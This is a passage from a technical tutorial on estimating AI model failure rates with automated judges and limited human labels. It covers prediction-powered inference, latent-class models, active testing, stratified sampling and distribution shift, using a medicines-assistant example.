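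Comparing two models is riskier, as Fiedler found with exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
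| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The wrong model came out ahead on the raw verdicts, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake much larger. Mistral Large was almost useless for judging Gemma's answers ($J$ = 0.09) but somewhat better for Qwen's (0.38). The correction divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch between the models. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overstated its lead. Across two judges and two labelling budgets, three of its four intervals excluded the true difference.

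Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model before deciding whether to share error rates. A large difference in $J$ is a good reason not to share them, but sharing can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero. Shared error rates still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge. Checking $J$ also requires labels for both models, which eliminates much of the labelling effort that sharing would save.

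### Inferring the judge's errors without labels

With one automated verdict per response and no labels, the failure rate cannot be determined. The flag rate depends on the failure rate, the share of failures the judge catches, and the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags, all of which are unknown. A flag rate of 8% could come from a perfect judge and a model that fails 8% of the time, or from a model that never fails and a judge that raises false alarms 8% of the time.

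Asking the judge about each response several times provides more information. A latent-class model treats the true verdict as hidden and assumes that the judge flags unsafe and safe responses at different rates. If its $m$ verdicts on a response are independent given the truth, the number of flags $k$ follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

$$k \sim \theta\,\mathrm{Bin}(m, t) + (1-\theta)\,\mathrm{Bin}(m, f)$$

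Three verdicts per response are enough to identify the two groups, but not to tell which group is unsafe. Suppose 6% of responses are unsafe and the judge flags 20% of those but 60% of the safe ones, perhaps because safe answers discuss more risks. The counts would be the same if 94% were unsafe and the judge flagged 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Analysts normally choose between the two solutions by assuming that the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones ($J > 0$). Here that assumption gives a failure rate of 94% instead of 6%, and collecting more unlabelled responses would not reveal the error.

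Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found judges for which the assumption fails. They asked seven open models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, and collected ten verdicts per answer under each of three prompts. $J$ was zero or negative in 7 of the 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, all involving the harder questions and a prompt that withheld the reference answer. In those seven, the latent-class model ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. In a simulation with $J = -0.30$ and a true share of 30%, it overestimated the share by 30 points, towards the reversed solution of 70%. Labelling 10% of the items removed most of the bias.

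The verdicts were also far from independent, because a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. The survey correction that Kaur applies to variants of one test template therefore also works for repeated verdicts. On the easier questions, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

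The standard latent-class model treats this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings, and none of its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted wrong answers contained the value calculated from human labels. Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation, which raised the coverage to 90% on the easier questions. The extended model needs at least five verdicts per item to identify its parameters, and even then identification can fail for some special parameter values. If the correlation is perfect, no number of verdicts is enough.

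In the settings where $J$ was positive, labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 points. This overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose labelled items with nearly the same mix of correct and wrong answers as the full set. Labels did not improve the ranking of unlabelled items, because when the judge hardly separates correct answers from wrong ones, knowing the truth about one answer provides little information about another.

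In simulations with a random 10% of cases labelled, the latent-class model and prediction-powered inference were both approximately unbiased, and the latent-class model was more precise. But simulated verdicts do not test how well the model performs when real judges violate its assumptions. Zhang and Martinez consider prediction-powered inference the safer choice when the evaluator has a random labelled sample and wants only an overall failure rate.

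### Combining scores from several classifiers

Different classifiers may make less similar mistakes than one judge asked repeatedly. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines such classifiers in a method called semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME). For the medicines assistant, the classifiers could be four judges that each give a probability that a response is unsafe.

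Each response then has a vector of scores $\mathbf{s}$. SSME models unsafe and safe responses as having different score distributions and fits both to all the data. It alternates between estimating the probability that each unlabelled response is unsafe and using those probabilities to update the two distributions. Labelled responses keep their human verdicts throughout. The fitted model gives an overall failure rate. It can also be used to sample plausible verdicts for the unlabelled responses, which give an estimate of each classifier's accuracy.

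The study tested the accuracy estimates but not the failure rate. Its datasets covered hospital records, toxic online comments, molecules and text classification. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME estimated accuracy on five two-class tasks with an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the closest alternative. Its error was 5.6 times smaller than with labels alone when there were 20 labels, 3.0 times smaller with 50 and 1.6 times smaller with 100. On two tasks with classifiers based on language models, the average improvement across measures was 2.3 times.

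SSME allows the classifiers' errors to be correlated, unlike many older methods for combining annotators, but it still relies on their scores to separate the two groups. If all four judges overlook that a response doesn't ask about the child's weight, their scores won't reflect it, and the model has to learn about the problem from the labels. Twenty labels are too few for that when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 6%, a random sample of 20 would contain no unsafe responses 29% of the time.

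### Training a safety classifier on its own verdicts

Unlabelled data can also improve the judge. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) trained a small language model to recognise harmful prompts and responses. They used 200 or 2,000 labels from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and treated the remaining training examples as unlabelled.

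In FixMatch, the simplest of the three methods, the classifier predicts whether an unlabelled text is harmful. If it is confident enough, its prediction becomes a pseudo-label, an automated verdict that training treats as correct. The classifier then learns to give the same verdict on a reworded version of the text. The other two methods also check whether a prediction has remained stable during training, and one combines three sets of predictions.

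Rewording can remove the detail that makes a text harmful. Translating texts into another language and back sometimes changed their meaning, so Dinută and colleagues also instructed language models to reword them while preserving any harmful intent. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Test | Labels | Labels only | Best with pseudo-labels | All training labels |
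|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.870 |
| Harmful prompts | 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Harmful responses | 200 | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.721 |
| Harmful responses | 2,000 | 0.689 | 0.709 | 0.721 |

These are the best of six pseudo-label scores in each row, so they somewhat overstate what a developer could expect from choosing one method in advance. The gains did not always carry over to other datasets. On OAIMod, a set of prompts from OpenAI, every pseudo-label method scored lower than training on the 2,000 labels alone (0.630 at best, compared with 0.659). With 200 labels, one method lowered the score for harmful responses on the XSTest dataset from 0.560 to 0.469, while another raised it to 0.630.

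The labelled sets also contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, but the medicines developer would have to label about 1,700 randomly chosen responses to find 100 unsafe ones. Pseudo-labels should not be used in the final estimate of a failure rate, because they repeat the classifier's mistakes. Treating them as human labels would hide the bias that the correction should measure. The developer needs a separate set of human labels to correct the trained classifier.

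### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. They assume that the human and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts, and that the evaluator has a random sample with both verdicts and a separate random sample with only the judge's. Let $b$ be the share of responses that pass according to humans, and $A$ the share on which the judge agrees with humans. If

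$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then no unbiased estimate based only on these verdicts can be more precise than one from twice as many labels without the judge. The judge can save at most half the labels, however many responses it assesses.

The study describes this condition as one where the judge is no more accurate at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. In a safety evaluation, a judge that never flags anything agrees with humans only on the safe responses, so $A = b$. The condition therefore covers any judge that is no more accurate than one that calls everything safe, or equivalently, any judge for which at least half of the flags are false alarms.

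To derive the bound, let $r$ be the share of responses with a given verdict, flagged or unflagged, that are actually unsafe. Under the condition, $r$ is at most one half in both groups, so the variance within each group, $r(1-r)$, is at least $r/2$. Averaged over the two groups, the remaining variance is at least $\theta/2$, while the variance before seeing the verdict was $\theta(1-\theta)$. The verdict therefore explains at most half of the original variance, so $\rho^2 \le 0.5$ and $\tau \le 2$.

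The example's judge does not quite meet the condition, since only 16 of its 36 flags are false alarms. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound to judges that make $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, and the limit becomes $2/\varepsilon$. The judge makes 20 mistakes and the assistant 24, so the limit is 2.4, compared with the 1.76 calculated earlier.

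High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will save any labels. A judge that flagged 6% of responses at random would save none, even though it would agree with the pharmacists 89% of the time and its flag rate would match the true failure rate. An informative judge also saves little when failures are rare. If the assistant failed once in 1,000 responses and the judge kept its present error rates, about 98% of the judge's flags would be false alarms, and the factor would fall from 1.76 to 1.02.

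The measured savings were mostly modest too. On MMLU, an exam benchmark, Dorner and colleagues compared verdicts based on a judge model's answers with verdicts based on the correct answers. The best possible savings factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest judges of 2024 assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts compared chatbot responses, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Earlier studies of prediction-powered inference rarely found gains equivalent to more than 50% extra labels.

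A judge that gives its confidence as a probability does somewhat better than one that answers yes or no. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, using probabilities improved the factor for every model. The factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. The theoretical bound for probabilities is narrower in scope, since it covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased estimate.

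An accurate enough judge can save more than half the labels. If the example's judge still caught 20 of the 24 unsafe responses but raised only 4 false alarms, the 400 labels would give an estimate as precise as about 1,240 labels would without a judge. A judge is most likely to be this accurate when checking a response is much easier than writing one. For example, a program that compares a dose with the limit for the child's weight may make very few errors even if the assistant makes many.

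The savings may also be larger for quantities other than a failure rate. With 20 labels, SSME estimated how well classifiers' stated probabilities matched reality about as accurately as an average of 539 labels would have. This is consistent with the bound, which concerns unbiased estimates of an average from one judge's verdicts, because SSME combines several classifiers' scores and depends on its model of those scores being approximately right.

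The bound also assumes that every response is equally likely to be labelled. An evaluator may get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by labelling more of the responses that the judge is likely to get wrong. One way to do this is to divide the responses into groups before sampling. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues with strong models, however, adding a judge to such a design still rarely did better than doubling the number of labels.

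## Choosing which inputs people should label

The pharmacists labelled 400 randomly chosen responses. The judge had not flagged 364 of these, and only four of those 364 were failures. The developer could probably learn more by sending the pharmacists a larger share of flagged responses. Active testing is a family of methods for labelling some kinds of response more often than others without distorting the estimated failure rate.

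The evaluator starts with a surrogate, a model that is cheap to run and predicts which labels would be most informative. For the medicines assistant, the judge can serve as the surrogate. The surrogate scores every unlabelled response, and the evaluator converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. The evaluator then draws a response at random using these probabilities, records its probability and asks a person for a verdict. This repeats until the labelling budget is spent, and some versions update the surrogate during the process. At the end, the evaluator weights each verdict to correct for some responses having been more likely to be chosen than others.

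### Why chosen labels need weights

Suppose the developer sends the pharmacists 400 flagged responses and nothing else. About 56% of flagged responses are unsafe, so they would find about 222 failures. Reporting 56% as the failure rate would overstate it about tenfold, since the tuned estimate in the previous section was 5.5%.

The remedy is to divide each verdict by the chance that the response had of receiving a label. Let $s_i = 1$ if response $i$ is unsafe, let $\pi_i$ be that chance, and let $S$ be the set of labelled responses in a pool of $N$:

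$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{s_i}{\pi_i}$$

A response with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 responses. Each unsafe response in the pool is selected with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $1/\pi_i$ to the sum if selected. It therefore adds 1 on average, so the expected sum is the number of unsafe responses in the pool.

Suppose the developer labels 117 of the 8,000 flagged responses and 283 of the 92,000 unflagged ones. Each flagged label then represents about 68 responses, and each unflagged label about 325. If the pharmacists find 65 failures among the labelled flagged responses and 3 among the labelled unflagged ones, the unweighted failure rate is 17% and the weighted estimate is 5.4%.

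If people label only flagged responses, weighting cannot correct the estimate. Unflagged responses would have no chance of selection, which violates overlap, and they probably contain about 1,000 failures. The weighted estimate of the failure rate would therefore be 4.4%, which is too low.

When the evaluator draws responses one at a time, the probabilities change after every draw. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a weight that allows for this. Let $M$ be the number of labels, $q_m$ the probability of the response drawn at step $m$, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ the probability it would have if all the remaining responses were equally likely. Its weight is

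$$v_m = 1 + \frac{u_m - q_m}{q_m}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

With a uniform draw, $q_m = u_m$ and the weight is 1. A less likely response gets a larger weight.

### Dividing labels between groups

A simpler design is stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, draws labels at random within each one, and combines the strata's failure rates according to their sizes. Neyman allocation is the division of $n$ labels that makes this estimate most precise. It gives stratum $h$ a number of labels proportional to its share of the pool, $W_h$, times the standard deviation of its verdicts, $\sigma_h$:

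$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j W_j\sigma_j}$$

For safe-or-unsafe verdicts with failure rate $p_h$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. It is largest when half the responses are unsafe. It is close to zero when nearly all are safe, so another label there will probably confirm what the evaluator expects.

| Stratum | Share of pool | Unsafe | Standard deviation | Labels out of 400 |
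|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 55.6% | 0.497 | 117 |
| Unflagged | 92% | 1.1% | 0.104 | 283 |

With 400 labels drawn at random from the whole pool, the planned standard error is 1.14 percentage points. Giving each stratum labels in proportion to its size (32 and 368) reduces it to 0.86, and Neyman allocation reduces it to 0.68. Reaching 0.68 with random sampling from the whole pool would take about 1,120 labels, or 2.8 times as many. This ratio exceeds the limit of 2.4 from the previous section, which assumed that every response was equally likely to receive a label.

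These are planning values, and they depend heavily on the four failures the pharmacists found among 364 unflagged responses. The 95% interval for the failure rate among such responses runs from about 0.3% to 2.8%. If the true rate were 2.8%, the same division of labels would give a standard error of 0.97 points.

An evaluator with no earlier labels has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot. *Position* (2025) describes a two-step version that uses part of the budget equally across strata, then divides the rest by Neyman's formula. A small pilot can miss rare failures. With 37 labels from the unflagged stratum, the developer would find no failures about two times in three. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further labels to that stratum, which makes up 92% of the pool. Shen and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum for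 each stratum's estimated variance and number of labels.

### What the experiments found

Berrada and colleagues tried active testing on five text-classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, hate speech and exam questions. They mainly evaluated Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and made surrogates by putting up to 50 labelled examples in a model's prompt. They were more likely to label inputs on which the surrogate and the tested model disagreed. Across four of the tasks, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, about the same improvement as labelling 47% more randomly chosen inputs. A surrogate made from the 7-billion-parameter model often worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter one.

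The clearest failure came when the 70-billion-parameter model, with examples in its prompt, served as both surrogate and tested model on film reviews. With 400 labels, the squared error was more than three times that of random sampling. The cause was wrong labels in the dataset. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 inputs where the model's answer clashed most with the label and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing the suspect inputs solved the problem. Both copies of the model were probably confident about these inputs, so they were rarely sampled, but any that were sampled had both a large apparent error and a large weight. Labelling mistakes by pharmacists could cause the same problem for the medicines developer.

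Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that neither of two adaptations of this weighting method beat random sampling when models wrote out their answers. They used strata instead. A small surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method groups questions by how much the answers vary in meaning. If $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, stratum $h$ gets labels in proportion to

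$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

where $N_h$ is its size. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using Qwen models and GPT-5.4, this saved between 15% and 28% of the labels at equal precision, or 22.9% on average.

The constant 0.75 limits how unevenly the rule allocates labels. The square root is at most 0.5, so no stratum gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another. In the medicines example, the rule would allocate only 45 labels to flagged responses, giving a standard error of 0.78 points. This loses over half of Neyman allocation's advantage over proportional allocation but protects against a misleading surrogate.

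*Generative Active Testing*, by Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical multiple-choice questions and one of school science. The method turns each question into a statement claiming that the model's second choice is correct, and uses the model's uncertainty about that statement to choose which questions people should label. The best selection rule had about 40% lower error than random sampling. But only two of the nine rules beat random sampling overall, so a developer who picked a rule in advance could easily have done worse than by sampling at random. Choosing simply by the model's uncertainty gave 4.5 times the error of random sampling on one medical set.

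None of these experiments measured how often a model responds unsafely. The medical questions test knowledge, and the hate speech task tests whether a model recognises hateful posts, which is more like testing a judge. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a safety result because it includes a test of truthfulness. Its method groups inputs into strata using the model's internal states, labels two inputs in each, and updates its variance estimates as labels arrive. It beat five other selection methods, which did not include simple random sampling, in 26 of 32 settings. On truthfulness it did best for three of four models, but for Llama 2 its error was about twice that of the best alternative.

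### When the surrogate is confidently wrong

Suppose half the assistant's answers about children's doses are unsafe, as in the first four labels, but the surrogate predicts with high confidence that they are safe. Each of these 1,000 responses therefore has a 0.02% chance of selection, one twentieth of the average. About nine times in ten, the sample will miss all 500 failures, which contribute half a percentage point to the true failure rate. In the remaining cases, each labelled failure counts as 5,000 responses and adds five percentage points to the estimate.

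The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the developer runs the test only once. This region alone would contribute a standard error of 1.6 points, more than the 1.14 points for the whole pool under random sampling. If the sample contains none of the region's failures, the calculated standard error will not reveal the problem either.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) observed this with real human labels in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They studied 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, using people's judgments of whether the evidence supported each answer. An automated score divided each system's 1,000 answers into ten strata. For one system, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, which implied that people's judgments would hardly vary, so the allocation rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. But people had rejected 23% of those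 answers, and the squared error was 71.7% higher than with proportional allocation. For another system, where people's judgments did not vary within the five lowest strata, the same rule halved the error.

The usual problem with the automated scores seems to be overconfidence. Making them more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 settings, while making them less extreme lowered it in 20. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with strata based on the scores and dividing the labels among them in proportion to their size. On three sets of human preferences, this alone reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with not using the scores. Adding the best possible linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference removed at most another 5% or so, because the strata had already used most of the same information.

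### Minimum probabilities and random audits

The most direct protection is to give every response a minimum chance of selection. Berrada and colleagues set the minimum at a tenth of the uniform probability. For the medicines developer, this minimum would be 0.04%, and the children's doses would still contribute a standard error of 1.1 points. Raising the minimum to half the uniform probability would reduce this error to 0.5 points.

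Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, mix the surrogate's probabilities with uniform ones:

$$\pi^{(\rho)} = (1-\rho)\,\pi + \rho\,\pi^{\text{unif}}$$

At $\rho = 0$ the surrogate alone determines the sampling probabilities, and at $\rho = 1$ the sample is random. The choice of $\rho$ affects the variance only through the average of $e^2(x)/\pi(x)$, where $e^2(x)$ is the expected squared error of the surrogate's prediction for input $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is labelled. A small probability therefore adds little variance where the surrogate is accurate, but a lot where it is wrong. The method chooses $\rho$ to minimise this average, while allowing for some error in the estimates of $e^2$. With enough data and a good estimate of the best $\rho$, the result is at least as precise as with random sampling.

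That is a weak baseline. Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted the method to their 19 question-answering systems, and it outperformed its random-sampling version for 18 of them but outperformed proportional stratified sampling for only four.

An evaluator can also reserve some labels for a random audit sample, chosen without using the surrogate's scores. If the medicines developer labels 200 responses at random, about 16 will be flagged and 184 unflagged. Adding 101 flagged and 99 unflagged responses gives the Neyman allocation of 117 and 283, so the audit doesn't reduce precision. Any failures in the audit that the surrogate rated safe also show where its scores are wrong. However, the audit is too small to find failures reliably in every region. It would include about two responses on children's doses, and even if half of the answers in that region were unsafe, it would miss all the unsafe ones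 37% of the time.

### Labelling for other purposes

Neyman allocation is designed to estimate one overall rate. A developer who wants examples of failures, perhaps to train them away, should label differently.

| Use of 400 labels | Failures expected | Standard error of overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22 | 1.14 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 22 | 0.86 |
| Neyman allocation | 68 | 0.68 |
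| Flagged responses only | 222 | No valid estimate |

Labelling only flagged responses finds the most failures, but only ones the judge can already detect. To find the failures it misses, the pharmacists have to read responses it did not flag, and about 99 in 100 of those will be safe.

A regulator may instead want some assurance about each region. If 59 responses from a region are labelled and all are safe, the upper limit on that region's failure rate is 5%. The developer could label 59 responses about children's doses and 59 about medicines in pregnancy, then draw the other 282 at random from the rest of the pool. After weighting, the standard error of the overall rate would be about 1.3 points, slightly larger than with a random sample of the same size. With random sampling alone, the developer would need about 5,900 labels to include about 59 from each region.

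Choosing between models requires labelling a different set of inputs. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) label the questions on which the leading candidates disagree most. In tests of accuracy and text quality on 23 datasets, this identified the best model with up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method. Such a method is unlikely to select a question that every candidate answers with the same dangerous dose, because the label would not help to rank them.

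## Extending results to regions without labels

The pharmacists' 400 labels come from a sample of the assistant's earlier traffic. Suppose a parenting website then recommends the assistant, and questions about children's doses (region A) grow from 1% of traffic to 20%. The developer has many new conversations, none of them labelled. If each kind of question is still as likely to get an unsafe answer as before, this is covariate shift. The developer can still use the old labels, but now has to give some more weight than others.

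### Reweighting to a new mix

Each label gets a weight that shows how much more common its kind of input is in the target distribution than in the distribution the labels came from. The estimated failure rate is the weighted average of the verdicts, where $s_i = 1$ if response $i$ is unsafe:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{labelled}}(x)}, \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,s_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

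Each label in region A gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and every other label gets 0.80/0.99 = 0.81. Region A had 2 failures in 4 labels and the rest of the traffic had 22 in 396, so weighting raises the estimated failure rate from 6% to 14.4%.

The new estimate depends heavily on four labels. Changing a single verdict in region A would move it by 20/400, or 5 percentage points. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

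$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 4 weights of 20 and 396 of 0.81, the effective sample size is $400^2/1{,}859$, or about 86. That is too high here because the formula uses only the weights, and verdicts in region A also vary more than verdicts elsewhere, since half of them are failures. Treating the two groups separately gives a standard error of 5.1 points, while 86 equally weighted labels would give 3.8. A standard error based on four labels is itself unreliable. Given region A's 95% interval of about 7% to 93%, the overall rate could be from about 6% to 23%, even if the estimate for the rest of the traffic were exactly right.

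The simplest remedy is to label more conversations from region A. Another 40 labels would reduce the standard error to about 1.8 points if the failure rate there stayed near 50%.

Recording more features, such as the child's age, would make covariate shift more plausible, but it would also split four labels among several age groups. Some groups would then have no labels, and weighting can't correct for that.

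### Combining weights with predictions

Weighting uses only the labelled cases. Another approach is to predict the chance of failure for every new conversation, for example from the judge's verdict and the topic, and average the predictions. A doubly robust estimate does both. If $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure, $N$ is the number of target cases and $n$ is the number of labels, the estimate is

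$$\hat\theta_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{target}} \hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \hat w(x_j)\,\bigl(s_j - \hat\mu(x_j)\bigr)$$

This has the same form as prediction-powered inference, except that each prediction error on the labelled cases is weighted. If the weights are right, the second term estimates the average prediction error in the target distribution and removes it, even if the predictions are bad. Wrong weights don't bias the estimate if the predictions are right, because the errors then average zero for every kind of input.

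When the model's predictions and the evaluator's weights are both somewhat wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose the true failure rate in region A is 50%, but the model predicts 30% and the evaluator uses a weight of 16 instead of 20. Region A should contribute 10 points to the overall rate (20% of 50%). The predictions alone give 6 points, and the weighted labels alone would on average give 8. The doubly robust estimate starts with the 6 points and adds an average correction of 1% × 16 × (50% − 30%), or 3.2 points, where 1% is region A's share of the labelled inputs. The total is 9.2 points.

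The method adds no information about region A. With the predictions held fixed, changing one of the four verdicts would still move the estimate by 5 points. Both halves of the formula also assume covariate shift, under which the chance of failure given the features stays the same. If that chance has changed, correct weights do not help, and the predictions are wrong too.

Zou and colleagues extended the tuned version of prediction-powered inference to shifted data by weighting the averages over the labelled cases. If $\pi(x)$ is the chance that a case of kind $x$ received a label, the weight is $1/\pi(x)$ for estimating the failure rate among all cases and $(1-\pi(x))/\pi(x)$ for estimating the rate among only the unlabelled ones. As before, a well-tuned estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one that uses the weighted labels alone.

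Zou and colleagues simulated estimates for the whole pool, using data sets of 50,000 cases in which the chance of a label ranged from 20% to 80%. The confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. For an average such as a failure rate, good predictions improved precision, and random ones made no difference. These conditions are much easier than those of the medicines developer, who labelled 0.4% of the pool. Zou and colleagues also knew the labelling probabilities, although they give a version of the method for evaluators who have to estimate them.

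The labels may also cover only the cases that an earlier process selected. For example, doctors order a blood test only for some patients, so the result is missing for everyone else. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, derive a doubly robust estimate for a model that moves to a new hospital when the old hospital's outcomes are incomplete in this way. They divide each case's weight by the chance that the old hospital would have recorded its outcome.

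The estimate requires four conditions. Whether a patient's outcome is known must depend only on recorded features, and patients with the same features must have the same chance of each outcome in both hospitals. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of having their outcome recorded. Finally, no kind of patient can be far more common in the new hospital than in the old one, because a few weights would then become very large.

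Ulichney and Coston tested the method on records from a US database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three hospitals with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. They simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answers. They also made outcomes for older patients, who were at higher risk, increasingly likely to be missing. Their estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected for the difference in pat ​mix but not for missing outcomes became more biased as more older patients' outcomes went missing. However, a method that made only one of the two corrections had about the same total error as theirs at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to compare.

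They then used real outcomes, such as raised levels of a protein linked to heart failure. The methods often gave conflicting estimates of how well the model would do in a new hospital. Nobody knows what the tests that doctors never ordered would have shown, so this experiment could not show which method was right.

In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston broke the conditions one at a time. Every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and whether it was known, or when the chance of the outcome given the features changed. The medicines developer would have the first problem if pharmacists mostly labelled conversations that users had complained about, because a complaint depends partly on how bad the answer was, which the topic and language do not fully capture. Song and colleagues found the same weakness in their house-price data. When the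 chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every version of prediction-powered inference and the ordinary estimate from the labelled houses were biased.

### What a comparison of the inputs can detect

The medicines developer could calculate weights by counting conversations in two regions. With many features, evaluators usually train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. Let $g(x)$ be the probability it gives that input $x$ comes from the target set. If it was trained on equal numbers from both sets, the weight is

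$$w(x) = \frac{g(x)}{1 - g(x)}$$

Questions about a child's dose are 20 times as common in the new traffic as in the old, so the right value of $g$ is 20/21, or about 95%, and the formula gives the weight of 20. Ulichney and Coston obtained their weights this way, using logistic regression on the pooled patients from both hospitals.

The evaluator can use the same classifier to test whether the inputs have changed, by keeping some inputs out of its training and checking whether it identifies their source more than half the time. The realism tests described earlier work the same way. The classifier can also show where overlap is missing. If it assigns some inputs a probability close to 1 of coming from the new traffic, the labelled sample contains hardly anything like them.

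The classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the change matters. If its only input is whether a question is about a child's dose, its highest possible accuracy is 59.5%, which it reaches by labelling those questions new and all others old. That is not far above chance, yet the estimated failure rate has more than doubled. If region A had grown only from 1% to 2%, the accuracy would be 50.5%, and the developer would need about 40,000 held-out conversations for that to be two standard errors above chance.

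Conversely, a classifier might separate winter messages from summer messages almost perfectly because the winter ones mention the date or the snow, even if the assistant handles both equally well. Using such a feature would produce extreme weights for no benefit. Deciding that the date has no effect on safety requires judgement about medicine and the assistant, and can't be based on the classifier's output.

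If the classifier does no better than chance, the inputs look alike in the features it can use. This does not show that they lead to failures equally often, because the classifier is not given any verdicts. For example, the recommended children's dose of a medicine might fall while parents keep asking the same questions and the assistant keeps giving the old dose. The questions and answers are indistinguishable from last year's, but many of the answers are now unsafe. Ulichney and Coston describe the assumption of covariate shift as not directly testable from the observed data. Song and colleagues advise justifying it by the design of the study and knowledge of the subject.

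### Two failure rates from the same flags

Suppose the assistant becomes available in a new country, where the judge flags 30% of its responses, compared with 8% in the old traffic. The developer wants to know the new failure rate, but no pharmacist has labelled any of the new responses.

One approach is to assume that a flag means what it meant before. Applying the old shares of unsafe responses among flagged and unflagged ones to the new country gives

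$$0.30 \times \frac{20}{36} + 0.70 \times \frac{4}{364} = 17.4\%$$

This is covariate shift, with the flag as the only feature. Alternatively, the developer could assume label shift, in which the judge still catches 83.3% of unsafe responses and still flags 4.3% of safe ones. The error-rate correction then gives

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.043}{0.833 - 0.043} = 32.6\%$$

| In the new country | Meaning of a flag unchanged | Judge's error rates unchanged |
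|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses that are unsafe | 56% | 90% |
| Unflagged responses that are unsafe | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| Failure rate | 17.4% | 32.6% |

Both columns produce exactly 30% flags, so collecting a million more unlabelled responses would not favour either.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this problem is general. Even if an evaluator knows the labelled distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, without assumptions about the classifier they can work out its accuracy in the target only if that knowledge and any assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label given the input. If two possibilities remain, some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other. Therefore, no single method can work for every kind of shift.

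Garg and colleagues give an example with a numerical feature that follows a bell curve within each label, centred on a different value for each. In the target, the same two curves appear in different proportions. Label shift could produce exactly these inputs if one label had become more common, but so could covariate shift, in which each value of the feature keeps its old chance of each label. Garg and colleagues show that the two explanations imply different error rates for every classifier, so any method that is right about one is wrong about the other.

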